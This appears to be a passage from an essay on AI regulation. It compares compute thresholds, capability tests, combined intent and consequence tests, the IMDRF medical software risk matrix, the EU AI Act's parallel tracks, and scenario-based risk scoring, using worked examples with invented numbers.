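Lawmakers can partly close the first of these loopholes by counting later training, as California does. The last is harder to close because it involves no extra training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The extra computation costs the developer money on every answer, so this approach suits a few valuable tasks, such as finding a flaw in an important program, better than a free chatbot for millions of people.

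Honest developers use all four techniques to save money or improve their products, so nobody can infer a developer's motives just from a model that falls slightly under the threshold. Like Bommasani and colleagues, Ansari would keep compute thresholds only as a first filter, but would add duties that apply when people use the model.

Direct tests of ability avoid some of these problems but depend on who runs them. A developer that tests its own model decides how many attempts to allow and which tools to provide. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 3% of attempts. The chance of seeing at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

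$$1 - 0.97^{n}$$

The chance of at least one success is 26% with 10 attempts and 95% with 100, so a developer who stops at 10 would probably report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who can try all week will find the ability regardless of what the developer reports. A regulator who accepts self-run tests should therefore specify the minimum effort and ask for the full records, including failed attempts.

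A government can run the tests itself and keep the questions secret, as under Executive Order 14409. But outside researchers then can't check whether the questions measure real danger, and a developer can't easily dispute a mistaken result. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for no public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

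### Requiring both flags or either one

Each test misses different systems, so a regulator could run both and apply strict oversight either only to systems that both tests flag or to every system that at least one flags. The invented numbers illustrate the difference, assuming the two tests err independently.

The intent test flags 60% of the 50 dangerous systems and the consequence test flags 90%, so both tests would flag 60% × 90% = 54%, or 27. Both would miss 40% × 10% = 4%, or 2. The same calculation for the 950 harmless systems gives about 8 that both tests flag and 197 that at least one does.

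| Rule for strict oversight | Systems flagged | Dangerous systems missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent test alone | 80 | 20 | 80*c* + 20*L* |
| Consequence test alone | 200 | 5 | 200*c* + 5*L* |
| Both tests must flag the system | 35 | 23 | 35*c* + 23*L* |
| Either test is enough | 245 | 2 | 245*c* + 2*L* |

Of these four rules, requiring both flags gives the lowest total loss when *L* is below about 9*c*, the consequence test alone does when *L* is between about 9*c* and 15*c*, and accepting either flag does when *L* exceeds 15*c*. The intent test alone never does, because adding a severity check would clear 42 of the 50 harmless systems it flags and miss only 3 of the 30 dangerous ones.

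The real gains would probably be smaller. A company that conceals a dangerous use may evade both tests, so more than two dangerous systems would escape. The table also leaves out the cost of running a second test.

### Purpose first, then severity: medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a matrix in 2014 for software that is a medical device in its own right. Software qualifies only if it is intended for a medical purpose. The matrix then assigns it a category from I to IV, with IV the highest, based on the patient's condition and the role of the software's output.

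| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Triage counts as driving clinical management, so a product sold to rank emergency patients would be in category III. If a product covers several conditions, the highest category applies.

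This corrects an error of the pure purpose test, which puts an app that advises on mild acne in the same class as one that diagnoses strokes. It also avoids the overreach of a worst-case consequence test, because a program that tracks hospital staff's working hours is left out of the matrix. EU medical device law also classifies software partly by how badly a wrong decision could hurt the patient. Schnitzer and colleagues consider that law's criteria more settled than the AI Act's, and suggest that decades of earlier practice may explain this.

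But a product that fails the purpose test stays outside the matrix, however severe the consequences of its failure. The assistant sold only for drafting is excluded even if nurses use it to rank patients. WHOOP's dispute with the FDA was about whether its blood-pressure feature belonged in the matrix.

The matrix also gives makers another way to evade the rules. A maker can move a product for critical patients from category IV to category II by saying that its output only informs doctors, when they actually rely on it for a diagnosis. A regulator would need to see how doctors use the output, because it can't learn that from the maker's description.

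### The EU's parallel tracks

The AI Act comes closer to the rule that meeting either test is enough. It uses purpose as the main test for its high-risk class and capability as the test for its systemic-risk tier. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the two classification schemes are independent.

Each track covers systems that the other would miss. A CV-ranking tool built on a small model is high-risk even though the model is far below the compute threshold. The systemic-risk tier can include a model like Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability Annex III does not cover.

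Some dangerous products are on neither track. A specialised model that designs toxic molecules isn't a general-purpose model, and that use isn't on the Annex III list, though other laws may apply to it. Ebers's companion robot could also fall outside both tracks if it runs on a modest model, because the second track doesn't cover a weak model in a sensitive but unlisted job.

The tracks also add costs and disputes. If a company sells a hiring tool built on its own frontier model, some of the paperwork for the two sets of duties may overlap. If different companies make the model and the tool, they may disagree about who has to deal with a problem. Ansari cites another researcher, Kontosis, who argues that the Act's duties for model developers leave much of the responsibility for harm in use unresolved.

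### Scoring each scenario

Novelli and colleagues objected that the draft AI Act assigned risk by broad fields of use. They proposed assessing scenarios instead, so that the same system could be high-risk in one setting and minimal-risk in another.

Their method borrows from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, and considers four factors. For the triage assistant, the *hazard* might be that it misreads long notes. *Exposure* covers the patients and rights that an error could affect, and *vulnerability* covers what makes them easier to harm, such as being unable to explain their symptoms. The *response* is any measure that reduces the risk, such as having a nurse check each ranking. Assessors also consider how these factors interact, since a misreading matters more when the patient can't correct it and no nurse checks the ranking.

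Novelli and colleagues then weigh the risk against the burden of regulation, using a test by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. In its simplest form, Alexy's test rates the importance of protecting one value and the interference with another as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), and divides the first rating by the second:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{importance of the protection}}{\text{seriousness of the interference}}$$

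Suppose strict duties would be a moderate burden on whoever provides the triage assistant. In a clinic where nobody checks its rankings at night, the protection is of serious importance, so the weight is 4 / 2 = 2 and strict duties are justified. In a hospital where a senior nurse assesses every patient first, the protection might be of light importance. The weight is then 1 / 2, and the duties are out of proportion. (These ratings are invented too.)

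Scenario scoring could correct some of the cases where fixed lists put a system's risk too high or too low. For example, it could give a low rating to a harmless tool that finds duplicates in a recruitment office and a high rating to a companion robot for confused patients.

Its errors would come from assessors' judgement. If another assessor rated the protection in the hospital as moderate instead of light, the weight would double to 1 and the answer would no longer be clear. A provider could describe the response too generously by counting on a nurse who is often too busy to check. Assessors would also have to score many scenarios for each general-purpose assistant and repeat the work when staffing or software changed, so *c* would rise even for systems that turned out to be harmless.

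Novelli and colleagues also offer a milder version, in which the fixed categories remain the default and an assessment confirms or rejects them. The final Act partly does this, because Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class. Legislators could also let authorities move an individual unlisted system into that class when a scenario shows severe risk. That would cover some dangerous systems missing from the list, but a start-up could no longer rely on Annex III alone to know its duties before launch.
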